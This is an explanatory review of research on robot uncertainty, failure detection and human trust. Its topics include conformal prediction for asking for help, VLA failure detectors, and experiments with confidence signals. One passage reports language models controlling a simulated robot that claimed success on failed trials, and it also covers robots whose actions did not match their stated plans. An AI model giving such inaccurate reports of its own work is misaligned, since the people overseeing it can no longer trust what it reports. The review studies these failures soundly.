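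These scores may be badly calibrated, so the next step measures how wrong they tend to be. People mark the correct option in a set of example scenarios. For each scenario, the system computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It then sorts these numbers from smallest to largest. With *N* scenarios and a permitted error rate *ε*, the cut-off *q* is the number in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

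Suppose a designer has 99 calibration cases and allows a 10% error rate. The cut-off is the 90th smallest number, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that number is 0.75, every option with a probability of at least 0.25 stays in the set. A guide robot gives 0.55 to the north stairs, 0.30 to the south stairs, 0.10 to the loading bay and 0.05 to waiting where it is. Two options remain, so it asks. If it had given 0.80 to the north stairs and split the other 0.20 among the rest, it would have set off without asking.

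The 90th number works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the numbers are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option stays in the set.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gives the right answer low probabilities during calibration, which raises the cut-off and leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B. Both models chose the right plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

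The robot's questions burden the person who has to answer them. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which it knew only in part. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, had to ask in every trial to plan equally well.

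Later systems decide when to ask the user based on what an action would lead to. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) considers the likely outcomes of several ways of behaving, and a model rates how well each one fits the instruction. When several fit, the robot asks the user one question that sets out the options.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% in the example is an average over all cases, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for any particular kind of case. Suppose ten of a guide robot's next 1,000 trips are emergencies. The guarantee permits about 100 wrong turns, so the robot could lead people the wrong way in all ten emergencies and still meet it.

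An emergency can also break the guarantee, because the argument about ranks works only if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If designers calibrated the robot on ordinary days, a case with smoke, running crowds and blocked stairs comes from a different source. The model may then give the correct exit far less probability than it ever did in calibration, and the robot can discard that exit without asking anyone. Designers could calibrate on emergencies instead, but Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled cases for each kind of task, and no building can supply that many real fires. Virtual evacuations might provide enough cases, but the guarantee would then hold only for fires like the simulated ones.

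A set of 99 calibration cases may also happen to be easy, which makes the cut-off too lenient for every later case. Ren and colleagues allow for this by tightening the cut-off until the chance of having drawn a misleading set is 1%.

Even in ordinary conditions, the guarantee covers only the robot's choice of plan, not the movement that follows. It assumes that the written description includes every relevant object and that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. In an office-kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

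The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. That is reasonable when the robot asks which bowl they meant, because they know what they want. It is much less reasonable when the robot asks someone in a smoky hallway which stairs are safe, because that person is following the robot to find out. Someone who over-trusts the robot may pick the first option it lists. Asking for help works well for misunderstood instructions, but for errors about the building the robot would need to ask somebody better informed, such as an operator who can see the fire alarms.

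### Detecting failure during a movement

A robot may understand an instruction, choose a good plan and then drop the bowl. To catch such errors, researchers build failure detectors, small programs that monitor the robot while it moves and raise an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong.

Robots need such monitoring because VLAs are much less reliable on tasks they haven't been trained on. According to *SAFE*, they typically succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at new ones. The most obvious signal to monitor, the probability that the model gives to its own actions, was a poor guide to failure. The researchers measured how often scores based on these probabilities were worse for a failed attempt than for a successful one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The result was 50–54% for a model called OpenVLA on new simulated tasks, and 58–69% for a second model,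 π0-FAST.

The detector in *SAFE* reads the VLA's internal state instead. The researchers noticed that these states tended to fall in the same region when the robot was failing, even on quite different tasks, and trained a small network to recognise that region. On the same tests, the detector scored 72–73% for OpenVLA and 80–84% for π0-FAST. So the model's internal state contains information about failure that its stated probabilities largely miss. They also tested the detector on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each.

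A detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Most recent systems set it by conformal prediction, using only attempts that succeeded. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that this limits the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm, as long as new attempts resemble the old ones. This method doesn't limit the share of failures that the detector misses, which matters more if a failure can hurt someone.

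In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit both errors, and counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. They trained their detector on the part of each failed attempt that came before the failure, so that it would learn what leads up to a mistake rather than what follows one. They compared methods of setting the threshold over 14 runs, dividing 218 simulated tasks into familiar and new ones in several ways. The table gives average results when the permitted rate of false alarms was 20%.

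| Threshold limits | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | Familiar | 19.2% | 72.9% |
| False alarms only | New | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Both errors | Familiar | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| Both errors | New | 15.5% | 37.0% |

With the usual method, the false alarm rate was close to the permitted 20% on familiar tasks and nearly double that on new ones. The method that limits both errors kept false alarms lower, but on new tasks it caught little more than a third of failures in time. Its figures also come from only seven of the 14 runs, because in the others it found no threshold that met both limits. When the researchers allowed no more than 10% false alarms, it found none in any run. Failing to find a threshold is still a useful result, because it shows the maker before the robot goes on sale that the detector isn't good enough.

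Most of a detector's warnings can be false if failures are rare. Failures were common in these simulations (1,258 of 2,180 attempts), so most alarms were correct (about 81% for new tasks in the last row of the table). A robot fit for public use would fail much less often. If it failed on 50 of 1,000 attempts, a detector with the error rates in that row would give timely warning of about 19 failures and raise about 147 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

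Results on a physical robot were weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues tested the detector on eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a toy mushroom on a plate. Averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, it caught about 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones. Raising the alarm at the start of randomly chosen attempts would catch 20% on average. The researchers set each threshold using only 12 to 14 successful attempts, so these figures are rough, but they give little reason to expect warnings from a real robot doing something new.

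The detectors also give people little time to react. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm at the moment of failure as being in time, so their detection rates don't show how many seconds of warning people would get. But more than half of the physical robot's failures were failed grasps, which happened 4.7 seconds into the attempt on average, so even an alarm at the very start would usually have given only a few seconds of warning. In two real-robot failures shown in *SAFE*, the detector raised the alarm after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can stop the robot from continuing, but it can't prevent the failure. A guide robot that warned people that late would already have led them the wrong way.

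Other groups are trying to improve both accuracy and timing. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and raises the alarm if either crosses its threshold. This can catch failures that one signal misses, but it also adds false alarms. If two independent signals each gave false alarms on 10% of successful attempts, the combination would give them on 19%. *FailureSpot* (2026) judges each moment of an attempt separately and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt this detector from its description, without access to its code, and found that it caught few failures in time on most of their new tasks. Either the rebuilt version was a poor copy or the method does not transfer well to other tasks.

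A warning would be more useful if it specified what was about to go wrong. The detector built by Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. On new simulated tasks, the three types it ranked most likely included the right one 56–60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. These predictions could help a robot choose between stopping and trying again, but they are too unreliable for it to tell a bystander exactly what to expect.

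### Why fluent speech is a poor guide to the robot's actions

A robot can describe a task perfectly and still do it badly, because its language comes from a model trained on enormous quantities of text and images, while its movements are learned from a much smaller set of recorded demonstrations. Many robots now explain themselves in fluent sentences, and a listener may take that fluency as a sign of competence.

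Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied VLAs that write out a plan before they move. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the model writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm takes the cream cheese. The researchers call this mismatch a gap in faithfulness. Hearing the plan would have told a person what the robot was meant to do, but not how likely it was to do it.

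A robot can narrow the gap between its written plan and its actions by checking that they match before it moves. Wu and colleagues have the model propose several sequences of movements, simulate the result of each, and use a second model to pick the sequence whose result best matches the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. But the method needs an accurate simulation of the scene, which would be hard to provide for a building on fire.

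Language models are also poor at judging whether a task has succeeded. *From Language to Action* (2026) had several models control a simulated robot and report when they had finished, then compared each report with the state of the simulated world. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, including those it had failed. The other models that failed also tended to overestimate their success. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have detected a failure. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

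Asking a model how sure it is helps only to some extent. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) tested ways of getting language models in simulated bodies to state their confidence. The methods improved every model, but how well stated confidence matched success still varied widely between models. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 when they told a language model to answer just "certain" or "uncertain". The robot's success rate was further from the target than with conformal prediction, and the user had no setting to correct it.

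A designer can have the robot's software take the probability of success from a detector whose performance has been measured in similar conditions. The language model would then put that probability into words, rather than choosing between "I think" and "I'm sure" itself. If the detector has never been tested in the current conditions, such as a new kind of smoke, the robot's reliability there is unknown, and it would be accurate for the robot to say so.

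## Does showing a robot's confidence help people decide when to rely on it?

A guide robot that can estimate its chance of being right can share that estimate as a number, a coloured light or a spoken "I'm not sure". Designers hope people will follow the robot when the estimate is high and look for another way out when it is low. Pilots in a flight simulator used this kind of signal well. There is less evidence from robots, and no one appears to have published an experiment testing a confidence signal on people deciding whether to follow a robot out of an emergency.

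### Why the signal has to change from case to case

People often know only one overall figure for a machine's reliability, if they know anything about it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that having only this figure makes it hard to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice.

Suppose a robot gives directions to an exit on 1,000 trips and is right on 800 of them. A person who would be right 70% of the time alone, and who knows only that the robot is right 80% of the time, should always follow it and will go wrong 200 times. If the robot instead shows a green light on 750 trips, when it is right 90% of the time, and an amber light on the other 250, when it is right 50% of the time, the person can follow it on green and choose for themselves on amber. They will then be right on 675 green trips and 175 amber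 trips, so their errors fall from 200 to 150, even though neither they nor the robot have become better at finding exits.

The gain depends on how well the person does without the robot. Someone who is right only 40% of the time alone would be right 775 times by deciding for themselves when the light is amber, fewer than the 800 they would get by always following the robot. The gain also shrinks if the conditions that confuse the robot confuse the person too. If thick smoke causes the amber lights and cuts the person's success on those trips from 70% to 50%, the light doesn't help them.

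A confidence signal could also spare people from having to judge the robot's reliability by watching it, which they tend to do too hastily. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that people observing a simulated robot judged its reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident.

### Pilots with an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter tested a changing confidence signal on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a display of its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

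Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. This is some of the best evidence for confidence signals because it includes a safety outcome as well as pilots' opinions of the aid. But pilots could have had fewer stalls because they rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or recovered faster after a bad start.

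These pilots were also well placed to use the signal. They were experts, they had a workable alternative to the aid's advice, and the aircraft's behaviour soon gave them evidence of whether they had chosen well. A visitor following a guide robot through an unfamiliar building has none of these advantages.

### What people do with a percentage

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, recorded more closely how people respond to a stated confidence. They asked 41 students to look for a hidden military target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. A detection aid then showed its confidence that a target was present as a percentage, with a coloured bar that lengthened with the number. The percentages were accurate, so three-quarters of the images marked 75% contained a target. Each student made 192 decisions and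 found out after each one whether it was correct.

The table shows how often students reported a target, and how often they did so when there wasn't one (a false alarm).

| Aid's confidence that a target was present | Reported a target, clear images | False alarms, clear images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 41% |
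| No aid | not given | 36% | 57% |

Students noticed the aid's confidence signal and acted on it. Spain and Bliss concluded that students had matched their reliance to the aid's confidence. However, students raised more false alarms when the aid stated 75% confidence than when they had no aid, which the researchers compare to automation bias.

But false alarms are a poor measure of over-reliance here. A student who can't see whether there is a target should answer "yes" whenever the aid shows 75% and "no" whenever it shows 25%, and will be right on three-quarters of both kinds of image. This produces a false alarm on every empty image marked 75%. The published averages imply that with poor images, students were right about 64% of the time at 75% confidence and 53% at 25%, so they would have done better by relying on the number more.

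Students said "yes" about as often as the percentage suggested, which psychologists call probability matching. People could respond the same way to a guide robot that announces it is "75% sure", with some following and others turning away almost at random. They can't use the number to decide whether to follow the robot unless they can compare it with their chance of finding a safe exit alone.

People also interpreted the same confidence level differently depending on what they had been told about the aid. Spain and Bliss described it to some students as an advanced system with superior test scores (the "expert" aid) and to others as obsolete (the "novice" aid). When the images were poor and the aid stated 50% confidence, students raised false alarms on 68% of empty images with the "expert" aid and 58% with the "novice" one. A sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" might similarly lead people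 to discount a robot's signal that it is unsure.

### Driving a robot that becomes unreliable

The main experiments with a physical robot had people drive it remotely. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants took a robot through a slalom course and could either let it steer itself or share control with it. The robot's steering became less reliable for parts of the run, which affected people's trust and when they switched modes. However, their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which suggests that some of them had trouble telling their own mistakes from the robot's.

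Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed that experiment to see how people responded to warnings. After each navigation error, a recorded voice announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. These warnings came too late to be confidence signals, but they show how busy people respond to repeated alerts. Only 39 of the 400 mode switches in the analysis were responses to a warning.

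Among people who responded to the warnings, those who had heard more of them before switching took longer to react to the latest one. They also trusted the robot less, yet left it in full control for more of the run. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own and settled for the easier mode. The way the researchers counted warnings may explain part of the pattern, since anyone who leaves a failing robot in control will hear more warnings before switching. Even so, these people relied heavily on a robot they had little trust in, so lowering their trust further might not have made them take over.

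In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) then tested an indicator of the robot's confidence. Holly Yanco, a co-author, describes the experiment in her slides *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people drove without the indicator and 16 drove with it. They had to follow the right path, avoid obstacles and finish quickly while doing secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did.

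The confidence indicator made no difference to people's trust in the robot, but those shown the indicator were better at dividing control between themselves and the robot. Designers would want this result because people relied on the robot more selectively without having to change their general opinion of it. The drawbacks were that people who saw the indicator switched modes more often and reported a higher workload.

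The comparison has a serious weakness because drivers without the indicator were 37 years old on average, while drivers with it were 22. Younger people may switch modes more readily or drive a robot more skilfully, so the indicator may not have caused all of the difference. The groups were also small. The 16 drivers with the indicator were split between a "semantic" version and a "non-semantic" one, and with eight people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the versions.

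A project report on the grants website Grantome says that status feedback can improve trust in a robot, while Yanco's slides report no difference in trust. The project included several experiments, so the two statements may refer to different ones. Both sources report that feedback increased workload.

Desai and colleagues also found that a questionnaire at the end of a run could miss an early loss of trust. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes ways to compare a person's trust with the robot's performance while the two work together. If trust were measured only at the end, a signal that corrected it during one dangerous minute could appear to have had no effect.

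### Robots and assistants that express doubt

*Sense and Sensibility* (2025) tested a social robot that discussed questions with 40 high-school students. On two easy questions, the robot argued for the wrong answer. Thirty students accepted both wrong answers, nine accepted one, and one student rejected both. Students with more experience of language models were less critical of the robot's arguments.

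On other questions, the robot gave right answers but appeared certain about some and uncertain about others. Students agreed with it significantly more when it appeared certain, so they took its apparent uncertainty into account, but this led them to reject more right answers. The researchers recommend that robots use voice and facial expressions to show uncertainty about information that may be unreliable. That could well reduce the number of wrong answers students accept, but this comparison didn't test it because it only included right answers.

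Research on text assistants shows why it matters which answers are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedged wording made people less confident in an assistant and less likely to accept its answers, but did not make their decisions more accurate. People must have lost about as much accuracy by rejecting right answers as they gained by rejecting wrong ones. The same review cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a confidence score for each case made people accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. This selective reliance improves decisions only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and the person has a better option when the score is low.

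Other experiments found that confidence scores had little influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI system, and its stated confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers. The quality of its explanations changed how much the confidence mattered. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four conditions that differed in how finely a display marked a language model's uncertainty, for example word by word or once for the whole answer. People's average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of five in all four.

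Results from text assistants may not carry over to robots, because someone reading an answer can check it again for errors, while someone following a robot has to decide at the next corner whether to keep following. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested a four-legged robot's expressions on 30 people, but the robot made these expressions after it had succeeded or failed. They mention confidence scores as a way to prevent over-trust, but did not test them.

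### Numbers, colours, sounds and touch

Showing confidence as a number lets people tell 60% from 95%, but they have to know what the number measures. Spain and Bliss's aid displayed its confidence, so a higher number meant that its report of a target was more likely to be right. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), a screen showed how *uncertain* a robot arm was, so a number near 100% meant that the robot was very unsure. Someone who glanced at "90%" on an unfamiliar robot could easily make the wrong choice about whether to rely on it.

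Colours have a similar problem. People can notice a colour faster than they can read a number, but its meaning depends on the context. Spain and Bliss used red for high confidence, presumably because a likely target is a threat, but on a guide robot most people would probably take red to mean "don't follow". The students had 192 decisions in which to learn the code and always saw the colour next to the number, so their results don't show whether the colour would have worked alone.

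Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, such as a driver with several tasks or an evacuee watching the floor. But the spoken warnings in the slalom experiment prompted few mode switches, and a fire alarm could drown out a soft chime or a hesitant tone of voice. Spoken words need less explanation than a light, but a listener can't tell from "I'm not sure" whether the robot is right half of the time or nine times in ten.

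People can use the haptic display without looking or listening. Its designers wrapped inflatable bags around the robot arm and raised the pressure from one to three pounds per square inch as the robot became less certain. A person guiding the arm by hand could feel the change. This design suits a factory worker teaching a robot a movement, but people don't usually hold on to a guide robot.

A robot can also signal uncertainty through the way it moves. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by van den Brule and colleagues in which nonverbal warning signals before poor performance gave people more appropriate expectations of a robot. A signal before the error gives the person time to act. The paper also reports that the form of an uncertainty display and the body it appears on influence people's judgements, so a design that works on a monitor needs testing again on the robot.

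These experiments used different tasks, people and signals, so they can't establish which way of showing confidence is best. The evidence that people notice a signal and change their decisions is clearest for numbers and expressions of certainty. There is much less evidence that people then reject more wrong advice than right advice.

### When people miss the signal or can't use it

The people who most need a confidence signal may be too busy to notice it. The slalom task kept drivers so busy that they had to use the robot's autonomous mode to finish in time, and the confidence indicator added to their workload. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing. But in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators in a mock disaster mission reported less workload when they had indicators describing the robot's surroundings,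 and they changed its level of autonomy sooner. Those indicators summarised information that operators would otherwise have had to gather, while a confidence indicator gives them something extra to interpret.

If a robot warns people only when it expects to fail, they will take its silence as a sign that all is well. The reliability of that sign depends on how well the robot detects failures in advance. The detector in the earlier example, with its 19 timely warnings and 147 false alarms, would stay silent on 834 of 1,000 trips, and the robot would fail on 31 of them. The chance of failure on a silent trip would therefore still be 3.7%, compared with 5% across all trips.

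An alert from that detector would not be a good reason to leave the robot, either, because the robot would still complete 89% of the trips with an alert. People would do better to follow the robot unless their own chance of success was higher than 89%. Those who learned to ignore the alerts would often be acting sensibly. The problem would be the detector, because changing an alert's colour or wording can't make a weak prediction more informative.

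Even an accurate warning is of little use to someone with no better option. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in four experiments that when participants lacked confidence in their own knowledge, advisers were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. People who don't know the building are in a similar position. A robot could help by stating its doubt and naming an alternative, for example "I'm not sure this exit is clear, and there is another one behind you."

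Finally, a robot that shows high confidence when it is wrong makes over-trust worse. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research suggesting that confidence values that don't match the true probabilities can encourage people to follow a system's advice. Someone who believes an inflated figure may follow the robot away from a safer exit that they might have chosen if the robot had shown no figure.

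People can learn to discount an overconfident machine if they see its results. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, experiments by Rechkemmer and Yin showed that whether people accepted a system's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence it stated. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants made this adjustment only when someone told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Spain and Bliss's students got feedback after every decision, but someone in a burning building may find out whether the robot was right only once, when it is too late to choose differently.

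### The missing test in an emergency

Researchers have come close to testing how people in simulated danger respond to a robot's confidence signals. In one online simulation, participants directed a robot through a collapsed hotel and saw how confident it was in its advice about treating survivors, but they were at a safe distance themselves. In the virtual-reality evacuations at UC Merced, participants were in the simulated danger, but the robot only admitted its two earlier wrong turns and did not indicate how confident it was in the exit it was pointing to.

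Researchers could fill this gap by adding a group to the UC Merced design whose robot expresses doubt before it gives dangerous directions. With about 100 people in each group, they would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a drop from 59% to 39% in the share of people who follow the robot. They would probably miss a drop to 49%, which would still matter in a real fire. Some participants would also need to receive safe directions, sometimes with high confidence and sometimes with low. Otherwise, a signal that made people ignore the robot altogether would look like a complete success.

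Such a test would also have to deal with demand characteristics, because participants may take a robot's sudden expression of doubt as a hint that they are supposed to leave it. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the robot express both confidence and doubt during the calm tour, so that its doubt in the emergency would not stand out. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing a robot's signals with its intended users in its intended environment, and checking that the signals arrive early enough for people to respond. A guide robot would need to give its signal before the person has passed the safe exit.

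## Can people learn a robot's limits from its movements and from practice?

A confidence signal has to reach people while they are deciding what to do. People would depend less on the signal if they already knew what the robot can't do. They could learn this by watching the robot move or by using it where a failure does no harm. A general impression of how good the robot is wouldn't be enough, because they have to decide which tasks to leave to it.

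### Showing a limit through movement

A robot arm that grips a cup and then stays still might be waiting for permission, or its software might have crashed, or the cup might be too heavy. A person who can't tell which of these is true learns little about what else the arm can lift. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't do it.

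Their software starts from two positions of the robot's hand: the point where it gets stuck, and the point it would have reached if the task had worked. It then looks for a movement of the rest of the robot that minimises

(difference from the intended movement) + (1/λ) × (sum of the squared steps between successive poses)

The hand has to stay where it got stuck, and the robot must not collide with anything. The second term keeps the movement smooth, and the designer chooses λ to set how much smoothness matters.

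The first term was harder to define, because the hand can't make the intended movement. When the researchers tried to match the joint positions of a successful lift, the elbow went down, which doesn't look like lifting. Moving the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand would have gone worked better. This makes the robot raise its elbow while its hand stays on the cup, or lean towards a shelf that won't move. The formula also rewards larger movements, so that people notice them.

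The main test used videos of a simulated robot attempting five impossible tasks, such as lifting an overweight cup, opening a locked cabinet and pushing an immovable shelf. Half of the 120 online participants saw the new movements, while the other half saw the robot back away from the point of failure and try again, three times in all. The robot's goal was correctly identified by 95% of people who saw the new movements and 60% of those who saw the simple retries. The first group also ranked the true cause of failure higher among five options, giving it an average rank of 2.0 compared with 3.0. This may understate their success, because one of the other options was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which is hard to distinguish from a cup being too heavy.

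Participants then compared the two versions and rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate. This complicates efforts to prevent over-trust, since both robots had failed at the same task. People may have meant that they trusted the robot to be open about its limits, which would be reasonable. They may also have expected it to succeed more often, which nothing in the videos justified. Kwon and colleagues didn't test whether people would rely on the robot for another task.

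The method covers only tasks in which the hand can't get where it needs to go. It can't convey a poor grip or poor camera visibility, so a guide robot that misreads a smoky hallway would have no suitable movement to make. The method also requires the robot to detect that it is stuck.

Less deliberate movements are easy to misread. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way to someone, choosing a new route or failing. They add that exaggerating a movement can make its goal clearer but the movement harder to predict, which matters to someone standing close by.

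### Showing people the decisions that matter most

An expressive movement shows one limit when the robot reaches it. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tried to show people more of a robot's limits before they used it. A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. On an empty highway, a self-driving car can steer slightly left or right without consequence, but when the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once.

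Robots that learn by trial and error often estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward they expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Huang and colleagues call a situation critical if the best action beats the average action by more than a chosen threshold *t*:

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

Suppose a guide robot can turn left, turn right or go straight on. In a lobby where every direction leads to a safe exit, the three values might all be 9, so the gap is zero. At a junction where only the left turn is clear, they might be 9, 0 and 0. The average is 3 and the gap is 6, so the junction is critical if the threshold is below 6.

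These values are the robot's own estimates, and people can learn from the ones that are wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose critical states include red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and empty crosswalks. One person might decline to ride in the car because it treats an empty crosswalk as a reason to stop. Another might notice that the list leaves out pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and be ready to take over when one appears.

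People noticed wrong actions much more readily than missing situations. In the first experiment, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. When one of the critical states showed the program moving the wrong way, people trusted it significantly less and were quicker to take control. When the set left out an important kind of situation, people's trust did not fall significantly and they were only slightly more inclined to intervene. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the program the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple.

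The second experiment used two driving programs with similar crash rates. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each program, ten random situations or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who saw the critical states said they would take control from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one.

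However, the same people were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either program. That would be an improvement if they dropped only unnecessary interventions, but dangerous if they also stopped intervening where the worse program crashed. An average over all the critical situations in the test can't distinguish these two possibilities. Participants also answered questions about set situations instead of supervising a moving car, which would have given them less time to think.

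Seeing a robot's critical states helps only people who know the task well enough to spot mistakes in them. Most drivers know that a pedestrian can step out anywhere, but a visitor to an unfamiliar building doesn't know which junctions matter. Someone who does, such as a fire warden, could check the critical states for visitors before the robot goes into use.

### How success wears away a warning

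People who learn about a robot's limit before using it may still disregard that limit after a long run of successes. *The Development of Overtrust* tested this in 2021 with a pet-feeding robot. The 110 participants, mostly students or people with an academic background, imagined leaving a cat at home with the robot while they went on a 28-day safari.

Each participant watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, then read either good or bad customer reviews. On each imagined day, they chose between a safari trip, with pictures and facts about the jungle, and a dull car journey to a village where they could check on the cat's feeding and call for help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant went on safari on all three.

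| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Before the trip, trust averaged 3.5 after a bad demonstration and 6.5 after a good one, but within a week the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points. The reviews affected trust less than the demonstrations did, and their effect had disappeared by the end of the first week.

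Neither kind of warning clearly changed what people did. After a bad demonstration, 52% of the cats died, compared with 64% after a good one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But with only about 55 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a real effect of that size, so it doesn't show that bad demonstrations are useless.

Participants imagined these uses, so no one's pet was at risk. They rated the robot as only moderately realistic, and although they said they had behaved much as they would in reality, people don't always predict that well. The most useful result is therefore the pattern over time, rather than the share of people who stopped checking.

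Some of that pattern is reasonable. Suppose a bad demonstration leaves someone thinking the robot is equally likely to be a poor one, which fails one day in five, or a good one, which fails one day in 100. After eight successful checks, the chance that it is a poor one falls from 50% to about 15%. The researchers acknowledge that critics might call their design unfair, since anyone would trust a machine with such a record.

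But participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, and by the end of the third week they had checked about eight times on average. They checked less as their trust grew, so they got less evidence about whether that trust was justified. A fixed routine would have avoided this problem. Under the scenario's rules, anyone who checked every other day would have saved the cat, however much they trusted the robot, but would have missed half their safari trips.

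A warning should last longer if it shows people when the robot fails. If a demonstration showed the feeder jamming on damp food, three weeks of success with dry food would give people no reason to discount the warning, but if it showed only that the feeder sometimes fails, each success would be evidence against it. The bad demonstration in this experiment gave people little indication of when the robot would fail.

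The researchers suggest that designers could program harmless failures at regular intervals, such as a coffee machine that overfills roughly every third cup. They admit that this would annoy users and damage the maker's reputation. It would also mislead people about the machine's real faults. The researchers also suggest milder imperfections, such as bad grammar, which might remind people that the robot can make mistakes but wouldn't help them predict when it will fail.

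### Telling people about faults before they start

Lowering people's expectations of a robot can make its errors less damaging to their opinion of it. *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI* (Washburn, Riek and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 35 people hung a banner with a mobile robot that made errors. Some had heard a description that led them to expect little of the robot, while others expected a lot. People with low expectations came to see it as more reliable and trusted it more. Those with high expectations came to see it as less reliable, but their trust did not change.

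The two groups' views of reliability moved in opposite directions, as they would if both were correcting a first impression, but this doesn't show that either group's final estimate was accurate. The low-expectation group also regained more trust after the first error, so a modest description doesn't necessarily keep trust low and may instead make people more forgiving.

Robot makers have a commercial reason to be modest about what their robots can do. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, cites an online experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people rated a robot and its service more favourably if they had heard about its abilities in advance. It also cites research in which errors did more harm after a period of good performance. But people who rate a robot more highly after a warning won't necessarily rely on it more selectively.

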